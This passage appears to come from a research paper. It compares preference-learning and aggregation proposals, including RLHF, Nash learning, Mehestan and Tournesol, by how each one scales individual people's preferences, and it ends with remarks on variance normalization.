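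| Proposal | How it scales each person's preferences | Does it state a scaling rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard RLHF | No individual scale; people count through their choice probabilities | No |
| Nash learning from human feedback | No individual scale; people count through their choice probabilities | No |
| Sign Estimator (Aouad and colleagues) | Equal randomness in everyone's choices | Only as part of the choice model |
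| Two anchors (Fang and colleagues) | No individual scale; the anchors fix one scale for the pooled data | Only for the pooled data |
| Variational Preference Learning (Poddar and colleagues) | Average probability of preferring an option to another | Yes, but for personalization |
| Mehestan (Allouah and colleagues) | Equal gaps between shared items, on average | Yes |
| Tournesol (*Solidago*) | Gaps that match those of the most active trusted users | Yes |
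| Heart transplant allocation | Each stakeholder's list of weights has length 1 | Yes |
| Ecoffet and Lehman's agent | Equal variance for each moral theory | Yes |

Only the last of these proposals explicitly uses variance normalization, and it applies it to theories rather than people. The heart transplant method gives the same scales as variance normalization if the features of an outcome are independent and have equal variance. MO-GRPO and GDPO also use variance normalization, but for reward signals.
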